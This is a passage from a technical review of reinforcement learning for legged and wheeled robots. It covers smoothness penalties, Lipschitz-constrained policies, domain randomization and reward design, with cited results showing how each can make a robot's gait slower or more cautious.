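The filter ablation used the first stage of training, in which the reward for similar actions was switched off, so removing the filter left nothing that directly discouraged abrupt commands. The filter did better than no command smoothing at all, but the ablation did not compare it with a carefully tuned penalty.

Cassie's developers kept both the action filter and the smoothness penalty because the filter removes rapid changes from the commands but doesn't stop the robot's body from oscillating. Large, slow commands also pass through a filter, as Yang and colleagues point out. They added a training loss that penalizes the difference between the target and measured angles. Because that difference largely sets the torque, the loss discourages any hard push, even a smooth one.

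### What smoothness penalties charge for

A filter acts after the network has produced its command. A smoothness penalty changes the network itself, and it can charge for the very overshoot that compensates for a filter. One of the best-known versions is CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues introduced in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It adds two terms to the training loss, here in simplified form:

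L = ½λ_T ‖μ(s_t) − μ(s_{t+1})‖² + ½λ_S ‖μ(s_t) − μ(s̃)‖²

The policy's average action in state s is μ(s). The first term penalizes any difference between the actions at successive moments. The second does the same for the actions in the current state and in s̃, a state made by adding random noise to the current one. The gains λ_T and λ_S weight the two terms.

The first term squares each change, so it penalizes fast movements more than slow ones. Moving a target by a distance A in n equal steps incurs a penalty proportional to A²/n, so making the same movement in half the time doubles the penalty. Suppose a policy runs at 50 hertz and its command jitters back and forth by 0.1 radians at every step. Ignoring the constant factor, the jitter adds a penalty of 0.5 per second. A single push that moves the target 1.5 radians in three steps adds 0.75, as much as 1.5 seconds of jitter. A penalty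 gain high enough to eliminate the jitter may also penalize the push too heavily.

Smoothing need not hurt performance on a steady task. Mysore and colleagues found that the CAPS smoothness penalty made policies smoother on every task they tried. On a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, a policy trained with CAPS followed commands about as accurately as one trained without it and used less than 20 percent of peak motor power.

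Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, got much worse results from CAPS on four simulated tasks with noisy sensors. L2C2, his own method, also compares the action in the current state with actions in artificial states nearby. But the size of the neighborhood depends on how far the state moved in one time step, and the penalty weakens with distance from the current state. The average scores after training were:

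| Task | No penalty | CAPS | L2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pendulum | 650 | 240 | 694 |
| Reach with an arm | 14.7 | −1.6 | 15.4 |
| Hop on one leg | 1,562 | 762 | 2,092 |
| Run on four legs ("Ant") | 2,724 | 911 | 2,763 |

On Ant, the average change in the command from one step to the next fell from 0.635 without a penalty to 0.002 with CAPS, so the commands were nearly constant. That is a problem in tasks like the pendulum, where the policy has to switch from swinging hard to balancing gently. L2C2 maintained the scores but smoothed less, with an average change of 0.531 on Ant, and it delayed or prevented learning in some Ant runs.

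Kobayashi took the gains for CAPS from its published code and didn't tune them for each task, although the original researchers had. His results therefore show that a badly chosen gain can make CAPS over-smooth, but not that CAPS necessarily does so.

A later comparison in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) supports the milder reading. With PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, CAPS raised the average score on the Ant task from 1,434 to 2,185 but lowered it on the one-legged hopper from 2,902 to 2,362. With another algorithm, SAC, it slightly raised both scores. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences mean little, but the large gain on Ant is evidence against a general rule that CAPS paralyzes policies.

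Another remedy is to penalize changes of direction instead of change itself. Grad-CAPS, from *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses the following term, with a small constant ε to avoid division by zero:

L_T = ‖(a_{t+1} − 2a_t + a_{t−1}) / (tanh(a_{t+1} − a_{t−1}) + ε)‖²

If the command a rises by the same amount at every step, the numerator is zero and there is no penalty, however fast the movement is. If the command goes up and comes straight back, the numerator is large and the denominator is close to zero, so the penalty is very large. A sudden step to a new value gets a penalty between these two. This penalty separates jitter from a deliberate push much better than the squared change does.

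The paper tested this by having policies follow moving reference signals, including a square wave, which jumps between two values. In the two tests, Grad-CAPS scored −14.3 and −14.2, while CAPS scored −18.6 and −20.7, where higher is better. In one of them, CAPS had the smoother output, with a fluctuation of 0.09 against 0.17 for Grad-CAPS, but followed the signal less well, so ranking the policies by smoothness alone would have put the worse one first.

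### Limiting how sharply the policy reacts

The methods that researchers now often use on humanoids limit a policy's sensitivity to its observations. A policy is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if, for any two states,

‖μ(s₁) − μ(s₂)‖ ≤ K ‖s₁ − s₂‖

If K is 2, an observation that changes by 0.01 can change the action by at most 0.02, so sensor noise produces only a small tremor. This bound restricts fast movement less than a penalty on changes between successive actions does. It prevents only large reactions to small changes in observation, so when joint angles and speeds change quickly during a jump, the commands can change quickly too.

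Chen and colleagues brought the idea to humanoids in 2024 as Lipschitz-constrained policies, or LCP. They add a penalty on the policy's gradient to the training loss. *DAMP* (2026), a recent method for training humanoids to walk, uses the same penalty:

L_GP = E[ ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖² ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and E is the average over the states and actions met in training. During training, the policy draws its actions from a bell curve centered on μ(s) with width σ. For a single joint and a fixed σ, the penalty is the average of ‖∇μ(s)‖²/σ², which is large if a small change in state changes the average action a lot. Because the penalty is an average, the policy can still react sharply in a few states if those reactions earn enough reward.

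Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, replaced the gradient penalty with a hard limit on how sharply the policy's output can change with its input. They divide each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input, so that no layer amplifies its input, and then multiply the last layer by a chosen coefficient. In their setup, this used about 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with 19 for the gradient penalty.

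They tested it on TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid whose policy commands torques directly, 250 times a second. In simulation, tightening the ceiling by lowering the coefficient from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the average change in torque between steps from 21.3 to 9.3, while the squared error in following the commanded velocity rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0039. At 0.1, the policy failed to learn at all.

On the real robot, the policy without any smoothing vibrated and couldn't walk, so some smoothing was clearly necessary. The other policies all walked, but their squared velocity errors differed more than they had in simulation:

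| Smoothing method | Walking forward | Turning | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties in the reward | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.037 |
| Hard ceiling (coefficient 0.2) | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.055 |

The hard ceiling gave the smoothest motion overall and the worst tracking in all three tests. The robot's joints also moved more slowly under it. In the turning test, they moved at about 60 percent of their speed under the gradient penalty. This looks like over-caution, which had barely appeared in simulation. The tests lasted five seconds each and the errors fluctuated widely, so the exact ratios aren't reliable. Shin, Cha and colleagues describe a trade-off between smoothness and task performance.

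### One bound for calm and impulsive phases

A task that mixes calm and impulsive phases can leave no acceptable value of K. Suppose a standing robot has sensor noise of 0.01 and its commands must not shake by more than 0.02, so K can be at most 2. On landing, the first sign of contact changes the observations by only 0.1, but the knee target has to move by 0.5 to absorb the impact, so K must be at least 5. With K set to 2, the robot stands steadily but lands badly, and it may learn in training to avoid jumping, while with K set to 5 it lands well but trembles when standing. A penalty on changes between successive actions creates a similar conflict if it has a single gain.

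Kwak and Hwang make the same argument in general terms: one constant can't be optimal in every region of the state space, so a global bound can keep training from reaching the best policy. Their method, ASAP, trains a second output to predict the next action from the preceding state, then penalizes the policy for departing from that prediction. The penalty is small for an abrupt change that was predictable. ASAP also includes the Grad-CAPS term. With PPO, ASAP raised the simulated walker's average score from 2,654 to 3,128 and cut a measure of high-frequency motion by 80 percent. But the hopper's score fell from 2,902 to 2,691, and the researchers suspect that ASAP smooths too much where the task needs rapid changes of action.

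Among the robot tasks, performance improved most on the one that needed the least movement, in which a simulated arm had to hold its hand at a target. The arm's average error fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimeters. A simulated ANYmal walking on rough ground also moved more smoothly, but its score fell from 16.7 to 16.1, well within the variation between runs.

A bound can also vary by direction. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, start from the fact that a joint's effective stiffness depends on both the PD controller and the policy:

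K_eq ≈ Kp (I − αJ)

J describes how the policy's output changes with the joint angles, α scales that output to a target angle, and I is the identity matrix. Tightening an ordinary Lipschitz bound shrinks J toward zero, so the stiffness approaches Kp. A very smooth policy may therefore leave the robot as stiff as its PD controller, because the policy no longer shifts the target angle in the direction of the push when something pushes the joint.

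He and Nakamura instead bound the effective stiffness, with a separate limit for each direction. One setting let a standing Unitree G1 yield easily to horizontal pushes on its center of mass, while the vertical limit was 100 times higher. With a single Lipschitz constant, they could not go below about 2 without making control unstable, and the robot still responded stiffly. In a test on the real G1, a falling 2.5-kilogram weight jerked the arm. The robot stopped swinging after 1.2 seconds with a policy trained with a soft limit at the hand, compared with 2.4 seconds for the baseline. The baseline was easy to beat because they had removed its penalty on action jitter and cut its other smoothness penalties to a tenth.

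Neither humanoid experiment tested fast movement. TOCABI's commanded speed never exceeded half a meter per second, and the real G1 only stood and stepped. It is still unknown whether a humanoid can sprint or jump under the same bounds. TOCABI's loss of tracking at walking pace is a reason to test this on hardware.

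## Why training across many possible dynamics can slow a policy down

Filters and smoothness penalties restrict a policy's commands, whereas domain randomization changes the robot that carries them out. The real robot has one mass and roughly one delay, so the policy trains mostly on simulated robots that differ from it. Training on these varied robots made walking around the gap the better choice in the earlier example, and it can also favor a slow gait on open ground.

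### The average and the worst case

Let c stand for one complete set of simulator parameters, or one "world", and G(π, c) for the total reward that policy π can expect there. Ordinary domain randomization maximizes the average over a distribution ω of worlds:

J_average(π) = E_{c∼ω}[G(π, c)]

Robust reinforcement learning, in its strict form, maximizes the reward in the worst world of a chosen set Ξ:

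J_worst(π) = min_{c∈Ξ} G(π, c)

Conditional value at risk is a compromise that averages over only the worst fraction α of the worlds. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and shrinking it toward 0 gives the worst case (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*).

Suppose a slow gait earns a reward of 1 in every simulated world, while a fast gait falls in a fraction p of them and earns 3 in the rest. If a fall earns 0, the fast gait averages 3(1 − p), which is better than the slow gait when p is below 2/3. If a fall earns −10, the average is 3(1 − p) − 10p, or 3 − 13p, and the fast gait is better only when p is below 2/13, about 0.15. Under the worst-case objective, the slow gait is better if the fast gait falls in even one world, however rare.

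| Worlds in which the fast gait falls | Slow gait | Fast gait, no fall cost | Fast gait, fall costs 10 | Best gait for each world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.85 | 2.35 | 2.90 |
| 15% | 1 | 2.55 | 1.05 | 2.70 |
| 30% | 1 | 2.10 | −0.90 | 2.40 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.90 | −6.10 | 1.60 |

The last column shows the reward for a policy that has information about which world it is in. It runs where running is safe and walks elsewhere, which earns 3(1 − p) + p. When p is 30 percent and falls carry a large penalty, this policy earns 2.4. That is 1.4 more than the slow gait, which is the best option without that information. Even if the informed policy had to walk slowly for the first tenth of the episode to identify its world, it would still earn 2.26.

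The worst-case objective counts only performance in the worst world. There, the informed policy walks slowly and earns 1, the same as a policy that walks slowly everywhere, so the two tie.

In this example, widening the ranges affects the policy only through p. Extra worlds that the fast gait can handle don't slow the policy down, so randomizing many parameters isn't necessarily a problem. A range can slow the policy down when it extends past what the fast gait can tolerate. That slowdown is reasonable if the real robot's dynamics might lie in that part of the range. The range is conservative, in the sense used here, only when the engineers already know that the real robot is nowhere near that end of it.

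### A slower trot on Laikago

Xie and colleagues found a case of this with Laikago, the quadruped from the action-filter tests. They trained policies without randomization, then made the simulated conditions harder until the robot could no longer stay up for 10 seconds. The policies were robust enough for the simulated robot to stay up with an extra 9 kilograms while trotting and 20 while pacing, a gait in which the two legs on one side swing together. The real robot carried 10 kilograms while trotting but only 8 while pacing.

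The researchers then randomized the robot's mass within ±20 percent, its inertia within ±50 percent, its stiffness gain within ±20 newton-meters per radian, and the delay between 0 and 20 milliseconds. The trot's top speed was 0.9 meters per second with this randomization and 1.1 without it, both in simulation and on the real robot.

The ranges suggest an explanation, because they include worlds where the unrandomized trot falls. In simulation, it fell when the delay passed about 17 milliseconds or when the stiffness gain, usually 40, dropped below about 27. If the simulator draws both values evenly from their ranges, 15 percent of worlds have too long a delay and 17.5 percent have too low a gain, so about 30 percent have at least one of these problems. The real robot has neither, with a gain of 40 and a delay of less than 4 milliseconds. The 30 percent figure is a rough estimate of p, since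 Xie and colleagues measured each limit separately and not at top speed, but it would be enough to make the slow gait the better choice in the example where falls are heavily penalized.

Randomization also did surprisingly little for robustness, at least in two designs that the researchers had deliberately made worse. One was a pacing policy that received no measurement of the body's velocity, and the other was a trotting policy with a stiffness gain of 160. The table shows the largest disturbance each design survived in simulation, averaged over three trained policies.

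| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Uphill slope | Downhill slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace without velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | 4° | 7° |
| Same, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | 4° | 9° |
| Stiff trot | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | 10° | 5° |
| Same, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | 12° | 1° |

Tolerance to delay more than doubled, though the real robot didn't need it. Tolerance to extra mass fell by half or more, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. (The stiff trot's figure of 18 kilograms varied by 12 between policies, so the drop for the pace is more reliable.) All four policies failed on the real robot. Without velocity measurements, the pacing robot often fell sideways, and training it with sideways pushes didn't help because randomization couldn't replace information the policy needed to keep its balance.

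Randomizing the delay alone worked much better. With the normal design and training delays of up to 20 milliseconds, the robot tolerated a delay of 32 milliseconds in simulation and on hardware. Xie and colleagues conclude that engineers should randomize only the parameters that matter. They don't report a top speed for this policy, so it isn't clear whether it avoided the slowdown.

### Too little randomization on TOCABI

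Ranges can be too narrow, despite what Laikago might suggest. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025) found this in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, using TOCABI, the 100-kilogram humanoid from the smoothness tests. They trained it to walk in one simulator, Isaac Gym, with three sets of ranges, and compared how well the policies followed speed commands. The errors below appear to come from tests in a second simulator, MuJoCo, set to the best estimate of the real robot.

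| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and link mass | ±20% | ±40% | ±60% |
| Added joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Motor torque for a given current | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

Compared with the reference ranges, the wide ranges raised the error by about a third and the narrow ones by about 70 percent. The narrow ranges may have done more harm because two simulators differ in ways that no listed parameter describes, such as how they calculate contact forces. A policy trained on nearly identical robots may depend on details that the second simulator doesn't reproduce.

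Cha and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy with wide ranges to conservative behavior. The root-mean-square error alone can't confirm this because it doesn't distinguish walking too slowly from walking too fast. Sideways walking and turning were about equally accurate under all three settings, so any extra caution mainly affected forward speed.

The results are also inconsistent. In another MuJoCo test, policies trained with the reference ranges averaged only 0.42 meters per second when commanded to go 0.8. The root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average shortfall of 0.38, so this test must have differed somehow from the one that gave an error of 0.201. The exact ratios in the table are therefore doubtful.

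### A bicycle robot that needed randomization

The Ultra Mobility Vehicle is a self-balancing bicycle robot that can jump. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained it to ride a mountain-bike trail in Zurich. It covered the trail in six separate runs at an average of 3.26 meters per second. In a side experiment, they trained one policy with randomization and one without, then tested both on simulated trails with all randomization switched off, which should have favored the unrandomized policy.

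The policy trained without randomization was slightly slower than the randomized policy, at about 2.6 meters per second compared with 2.7. It also fell less often, surviving 88 percent of runs on the hardest trails compared with 78 percent. If either policy was too cautious, it was the one trained without randomization. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference in speed could be chance.

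The unrandomized policy may have been slower for a reason unrelated to hedging. The researchers also randomized the robot's speed at the start of an episode, from 0 to 2 meters per second. They found this especially useful because it let the robot discover stable forward motion almost immediately. Switching off all randomization presumably removed that help too, which may have made fast riding harder to discover.

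On the real robot, policies trained with randomization were clearly better, because those trained without it vibrated strongly and fell at once. But the policies without randomization were also trained without simulated sensor noise, and a policy trained only on noiseless measurements would be expected to vibrate. The result therefore shows that the bicycle needed some kind of variation in training, but not that it needed varied masses or friction.

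Some robots can learn to walk without training on varied dynamics. In *Learning to Walk without Dynamics Randomization*, Dao, Duan and colleagues trained the two-legged robot Cassie on a single fixed model, and it walked at up to 2.6 meters per second on hardware, its fastest recorded walk at the time. They carefully modeled the motor delay and the inertia of the spinning rotors, but they weren't sure why the policy transferred from simulation to hardware. Cassie also has springs in its legs, which may reduce the effect of small errors in the timing of a step. The researchers didn't train a randomized policy for comparison, so nobody knows whether randomization would have slowed Cassie down.

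The bicycle is also a counterexample to the worked example's assumption that going slowly is always safe. On an indoor track, it had to ride up a ramp, clear a gap of 1.2 meters and land on a staircase. If it took the turn before the ramp too fast, it slipped off the ramp, and if it crossed the ramp too fast, it flew over the whole staircase and hit the floor hard. But if it went too slowly, the rear wheel struck the edge of the stairs, which burst tires and broke carbon frames. Jenelten and colleagues spent several months adjusting the randomization and the track to get a policy that was slow enough to avoid the first two problems and fast enough to avoid the third. The final version succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 99 percent in simulation. For a jump like this, a policy has to keep its speed within a certain range, and training that pushes it toward the low end makes the robot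 less safe.

### Softening the worst case

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have long known that planning for the worst case can make a policy too cautious. In *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018) compare this caution to choosing teaching over founding a startup because only the startup can go bankrupt. Their "soft-robust" objective uses a weighted average of performance across the possible dynamics instead of the worst case. Putting all the weight on one set of dynamics gives ordinary training, with no protection against errors in the model. Shifting weight toward unfavorable dynamics makes the policy more cautious.

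The researchers tested this on small simulated problems. In one, the policy had to balance a pole on a cart, with five possible pole lengths drawn at random around a normal length of 0.3. An ordinary policy did well near the normal length but worse at the extremes. A worst-case policy scored about the same at every length, but near the normal length it did worse than the soft-robust policy. The soft-robust policy also beat the ordinary one on longer poles. A second problem, swinging up a pendulum of uncertain mass, gave a similar pattern, but its scores varied so much that the researchers compared only each method's best 200 episodes, which makes unreliable policies look better than they are.

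The soft-robust objective has the same form as J_average, so an engineer who uses domain randomization is already optimizing one. It can therefore offer only limited help to a robot like Laikago, which lost speed even though nobody optimized for the worst case. The engineer can still adjust the weighting. In the worked example with heavily penalized falls, suppose the simulator draws the dangerous worlds half as often, so that p drops from 30 to 15 percent. The fast gait's average then rises from −0.90 to 1.05, just enough to beat the slow gait, and the policy still practices in every world it did before.

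### Letting the policy find out

Reweighting still gives the policy no information about which dynamics apply. A policy can often infer some of them from a record of the robot's recent movements. For instance, if a joint keeps sagging below its target, the robot is probably carrying a load.

In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) add random torques to the joints instead of randomizing a long list of parameters. Half of the simulated robots get a new random torque at every control step. These torques change too fast for the policy to learn about them, so it can only react. The other half get an offset that stays constant for the whole episode, much like an unknown payload. The policy sees recent joint errors, so it can learn to compensate for this offset.

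In simulated tests with altered body mass, this combination improved the success rate by an average of 53 percent over step-by-step torques alone. It also transferred to two real quadrupeds, ANYmal C and the Unitree A1. The simulated comparisons used a fixed command of 0.5 meters per second, so they did not measure top speed.

When random forces above 5 newtons or torques above 3 newton-meters acted directly on ANYmal's body during training, the policy did not learn a timid shuffle. It learned to pronk, or bounce on all four legs at once. The gait withstood pushes well but wasted energy, and Campanaro and colleagues considered it unsuitable for the real robot.

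Cha and colleagues built on this approach for TOCABI. At the start of each episode, they give a small neural network random weights, and the network converts the robot's current state into extra torques. These torques can imitate effects that ordinary randomization leaves out, such as springiness in a joint. When commanded to move at 0.8 meters per second in MuJoCo, their policies averaged 0.83, compared with 0.72 for Campanaro's method and 0.42 for ordinary randomization. When they added joint springs to the simulation, which none of the policies had trained with, the averages fell to 0.36, 0.06 and zero, respectively.

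On the laboratory floor, the three methods followed commands about equally well. But on a soft gym mat, with extra weight on the robot, every policy trained with ordinary randomization fell, while every policy trained with the new method kept walking. So greater robustness didn't have to make the robot slower, at least at walking speeds.

This may be partly because only half of the simulated robots experienced the random torques, which Cha and colleagues found necessary for learning a proper gait. If a robot with a fast gait falls only when disturbed, leaving half of the robots undisturbed cuts p in half. OmniXtreme, the system for flips and breakdancing, instead uses moderate randomization first and aggressive randomization later.

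### What a robot can't find out in time

Some facts about the world are easier for a robot to discover than others. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to put a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the farther one accepts any size. The arm can learn how strongly it responds to commands within a few movements, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying it in a hole, so the safe choice is the farther box.

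The SIRSA method trains a policy to be cautious only about what remains unknown. Several networks estimate the world's parameters from recent experience, and their disagreement measures the remaining uncertainty. The policy receives both the estimate and the uncertainty, and training concentrates on the worst fraction α of the worlds that are still plausible. In the peg task, an α of 0.5 worked best, and smaller values made the policy too cautious.

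The table compares SIRSA with several alternatives on the peg task and on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with uncertain mass, joint friction and joint failures. For each task, it gives the average score and the score in the worst world sampled. EPOpt, an earlier method, trains one policy on the worst worlds in the entire range.

| Method | Runner, average | Runner, worst | Peg, average | Peg, worst |
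|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt, full range | 2,717 | 2,272 | 75 | 43 |
| EPOpt, told a narrower range | 4,477 | 3,806 | 97 | 71 |
| Learning from history, no extra caution | 4,393 | 3,774 | 101 | 74 |
| SIRSA | 4,872 | 4,146 | 110 | 83 |
| Told the true parameters | 4,851 | 4,246 | 122 | 78 |

Most of SIRSA's large advantage over the first row comes from better information at the start. SIRSA also receives a narrower range for each test, and giving EPOpt that same range closes about four fifths of the gap on the runner. This favors measuring the robot before training, since measuring its mass narrows the range without a more complex algorithm.

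The researchers also tested the runner with the full range as the only starting information. EPOpt scored 1,516, while SIRSA scored 4,281, about the same as with the true parameters. But another risk-averse method that used no history scored 3,598, so EPOpt may be a weak baseline. SIRSA scored about 19 percent higher than this stronger baseline. All of these tests were in simulation.

In a simpler test, a moving point had to get around an obstacle. When only the point's speed was uncertain, the policy that learned from history did better than a cautious one, because it could determine the speed from a single step. The cautious policy did better when only the obstacle's size was uncertain, because the other policy could learn the size only by hitting the obstacle.

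A robot approaching a gap may not know whether it is strong enough to jump or whether the far edge will hold when it lands. A few steps can reveal a heavy payload or a slow motor, and a policy with memory can use that information to judge the robot's strength. Past steps reveal much less about the far edge and can't settle whether it will hold, so the decision to jump still depends on how often the edge gave way in training and how large the penalty was for each fall.

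## What makes a robot shuffle or stand still

A robot may take short, low steps to hedge against uncertain dynamics, but a badly weighted reward can produce the same gait on ordinary simulated ground. An engineer has to measure the gait before looking for a cause, because small steps may be normal for that robot at that speed.

### Measuring a shuffle

The useful measurements are foot clearance (how high a swinging foot rises above the ground), air time (how long it stays up), step length, and the robot's actual speed as a share of the commanded speed. Engineers also measure the duty factor β, the fraction of each stride that a foot spends on the ground. If v is the robot's speed and f the number of strides per second, then

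stride length = v/f

air time = (1 − β)/f

average speed of a swinging foot = v/(1 − β)

The last line follows because each foot has to cover the whole stride while it is in the air. If a robot's feet can swing at an average of 5 meters per second, it can't go faster than 1 meter per second if each foot is on the ground 80 percent of the time. At 35 percent, the limit is 3.25 meters per second.

What counts as normal depends on the gait. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram quadruped, at three target speeds, and it developed a different gait at each. They compared it with animals using the Froude number, v²/(gh), where h is hip height. Animals of different sizes but similar build tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number. The table lists the duty factors the researchers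 set in a hand-designed controller for comparison.

| Gait | Speed of the real A1 | Froude number | Duty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.40 m/s | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Trot | 0.91 m/s | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Bounce | 1.71 m/s | 1.11 | 0.35 |

A humanoid with hips 90 centimeters up would have to move at 3.1 meters per second to match the Froude number of the A1's bounce. At 1.7 meters per second, it would therefore be unusual for the A1 to keep each foot on the ground for 60 percent of the stride, but normal for the humanoid.

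Low foot clearance alone is weak evidence that a robot is over-cautious. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) reports that clearance generally rises with speed, but that pronking had much lower clearance than the other gaits on every terrain. Pronking, in which the robot bounces on all four legs at once, is not a cautious gait. A fair comparison uses several of these measures and tests policies on the same terrain at the same speed.

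### How slippery ground could shorten steps

A foot can push sideways or forward with at most μ times the force pressing it down, where μ is the friction coefficient. Averaged over a stride, the downward force equals the robot's weight, so the robot can't accelerate horizontally at more than about μg. Turning at angular speed ω while moving at speed v takes an acceleration of vω, which gives

vω ≤ μg

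Friction limits how fast a robot can turn and accelerate. At 5 meters per second, the robot can turn at up to about 0.6 radians per second if the friction coefficient is 0.3, and 2.0 if it is 1. Tao and colleagues found that stable running in their BlackPanther2 training roughly followed this limit. Reaching 5 meters per second from a standstill takes at least 1.7 seconds at the lower friction and half a second at the higher, so a robot on slippery ground can lag behind its command without being cautious.

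Friction also limits step length at constant speed. In a simple model of a biped with one foot down, the force from the foot has to point at the center of mass, or the body starts to rotate. If the foot is a horizontal distance x from the center of mass, which is at height h, the horizontal part of that force is x/h times the vertical part. With a friction coefficient of μ, the foot slips if x is more than μh, so a step that starts with the foot x ahead of the body and ends with it x behind can be at most 2μh long. For a center of mass 1 meter up, that is 60 centimeters when μ is 0.3 and 20 centimeters when μ is 0.1.

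Motion planners that calculate steps from equations shorten them on slippery ground. In *Pattern Generation for Walking on Slippery Terrains* (2017), a simulated biped walks from ground with a friction coefficient of 0.4 onto ground with a coefficient of 0.16. The planner, which has this information in advance, slows the robot, shortens its steps, and moves the point of pressure from heel to toe during each step so that it stays closer to the center of mass. *Footstep Adjustment for Biped Push Recovery on Slippery Surfaces* (2021) describes a controller that varies step length as widely as necessary when friction is ample.

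Low friction settings can also reduce foot clearance. *Contact-Implicit Trajectory Optimization using an Analytically Solvable Contact Model* (2020) planned a trot for ANYmal, then cut ground friction to a fifth of its original value and planned again. The new plan lifted the feet significantly less, apparently because feet close to the ground can regain contact quickly.

These results depend partly on treating a slip as something to avoid. In *Dynamic Walking on Slippery Surfaces*, Ma, Or and Ames (2018) instead planned a gait that includes slipping, and their two-legged robot AMBER-3M used it to walk stably on both a lubricated surface and a rough one. Reinforcement learning also allows slipping unless the reward penalizes it, as Spot's reward did. Low friction combined with a heavy slip penalty is therefore more likely to cause shuffling than low friction alone.

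None of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Controlled experiments that train the same policy at several friction values and measure its gait are hard to find, so it's unclear how much slippery ground contributes to a trained robot's shuffle. An engineer can check a particular robot by recording the forces under its feet. If the horizontal force rarely comes near μ times the vertical force, friction isn't directly limiting the steps, though a policy that can't sense friction may still take short steps in case the ground is slippery. To test whether low friction is the cause, the engineer can retrain with the simulated friction raised to its measured value and everything else unchanged.

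### Bouncy, soft and bumpy ground

Restitution is the fraction of its impact speed that a foot keeps when it rebounds. A foot that lands at 1 meter per second with a restitution of 0.5 would leave the ground for a tenth of a second if the leg didn't press it down, and it couldn't push during that time. Training on bouncy ground could therefore favor feet that land slowly and never rise far. But in *CoRe-MoE*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid with restitution between 0.05 and 0.5, and the real robot still ran at up to 2.5 meters per second outdoors. They didn't train a version without the bounce, so it could still have had a smaller effect.

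Soft ground might instead favor lifting the feet higher. With its weight on two feet, the A1 would sink 2 centimeters into ground with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per meter, and each foot would have to rise that far just to get free. But a policy could also respond by lifting the feet less often.

The closest thing to a test of ground settings in reinforcement learning is work on rough terrain, where the harsher setting helped. Fu and colleagues trained on bumpy ground instead of rewarding foot clearance or pushing the robot at random. They report that the bumps led to larger foot clearance and better performance on the real robot. On perfectly flat ground, all ten of their training runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits. A robot that barely lifts its feet can still walk on flat ground, but its feet catch on bumps. The paper gives no figures for clearance, so the size of the effect is unknown.

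To prepare the robot for rocks and unstable planks, Fu and colleagues made the simulated bumps sharper, widened the friction range from 0.6–1.2 to 0.05–4.5, and raised the maximum payload from 0.5 to 6 kilograms. The real A1 crossed this terrain with an irregular walk, stepping over rocks of different heights. The researchers tested it there only at the lowest speed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the harsher training would have kept the robot from trotting or bouncing.

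Random pushes could encourage quick, short steps. In the pendulum model of balance, a shoved robot's distance from balance grows by a factor of e^(t√(g/h)) in t seconds if it doesn't take a step. If the robot's center of mass is at a height h of 27 centimeters, the distance grows 1.8 times in a tenth of a second and about 6 times in three tenths, so stepping early makes recovery much easier. But strong random forces led ANYmal to pronk, as described earlier, so pushes can also produce gaits other than a shuffle. Retraining with the same reward but without the pushes would show whether they caused the shuffle.

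### When standing still pays

A reward function can make standing still attractive even if every physical setting is accurate. Tao and colleagues reward speed tracking with a common formula:

r = exp(−(v_command − v)²)

A robot that follows its command exactly earns a reward of 1. If the command is 0.5 m/s, a robot that stands still earns 0.78, so walking gains at most 0.22. If the penalties for moving exceed that, the robot gets a higher total reward by standing still.

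A fast command causes a different problem. At a commanded speed of 3 meters per second, a stationary robot earns almost no reward, and speeding up to 0.5 meters per second adds only about 0.002. Even tiny penalties outweigh that gain, so training may never reach the speeds at which running earns a substantial reward. BlackPanther2's adaptive commands avoid this by staying close to the robot's current speed. To test for either problem, an engineer can raise the tracking weight or change the width of the reward curve without changing the physics.

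Fu and colleagues used a reward that favored moving over standing still by a wider margin. The robot received 20 times the target speed for staying upright, minus 20 times its speed error and 0.04 times the mechanical power of its motors. If it stood still, the first two terms canceled and its reward was zero. At the target speed, its reward was positive as long as it used less than 500 joules per meter. In simulation it used about 31 joules per meter when walking and 91 when bouncing, so standing still would have earned more reward than bouncing only if the energy penalty were more than five times as large.

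The A1 first learned to stand still, around iteration 500 of 15,000, and then began to move. An engineer who stopped training before it moved might have concluded that the settings were too strict.

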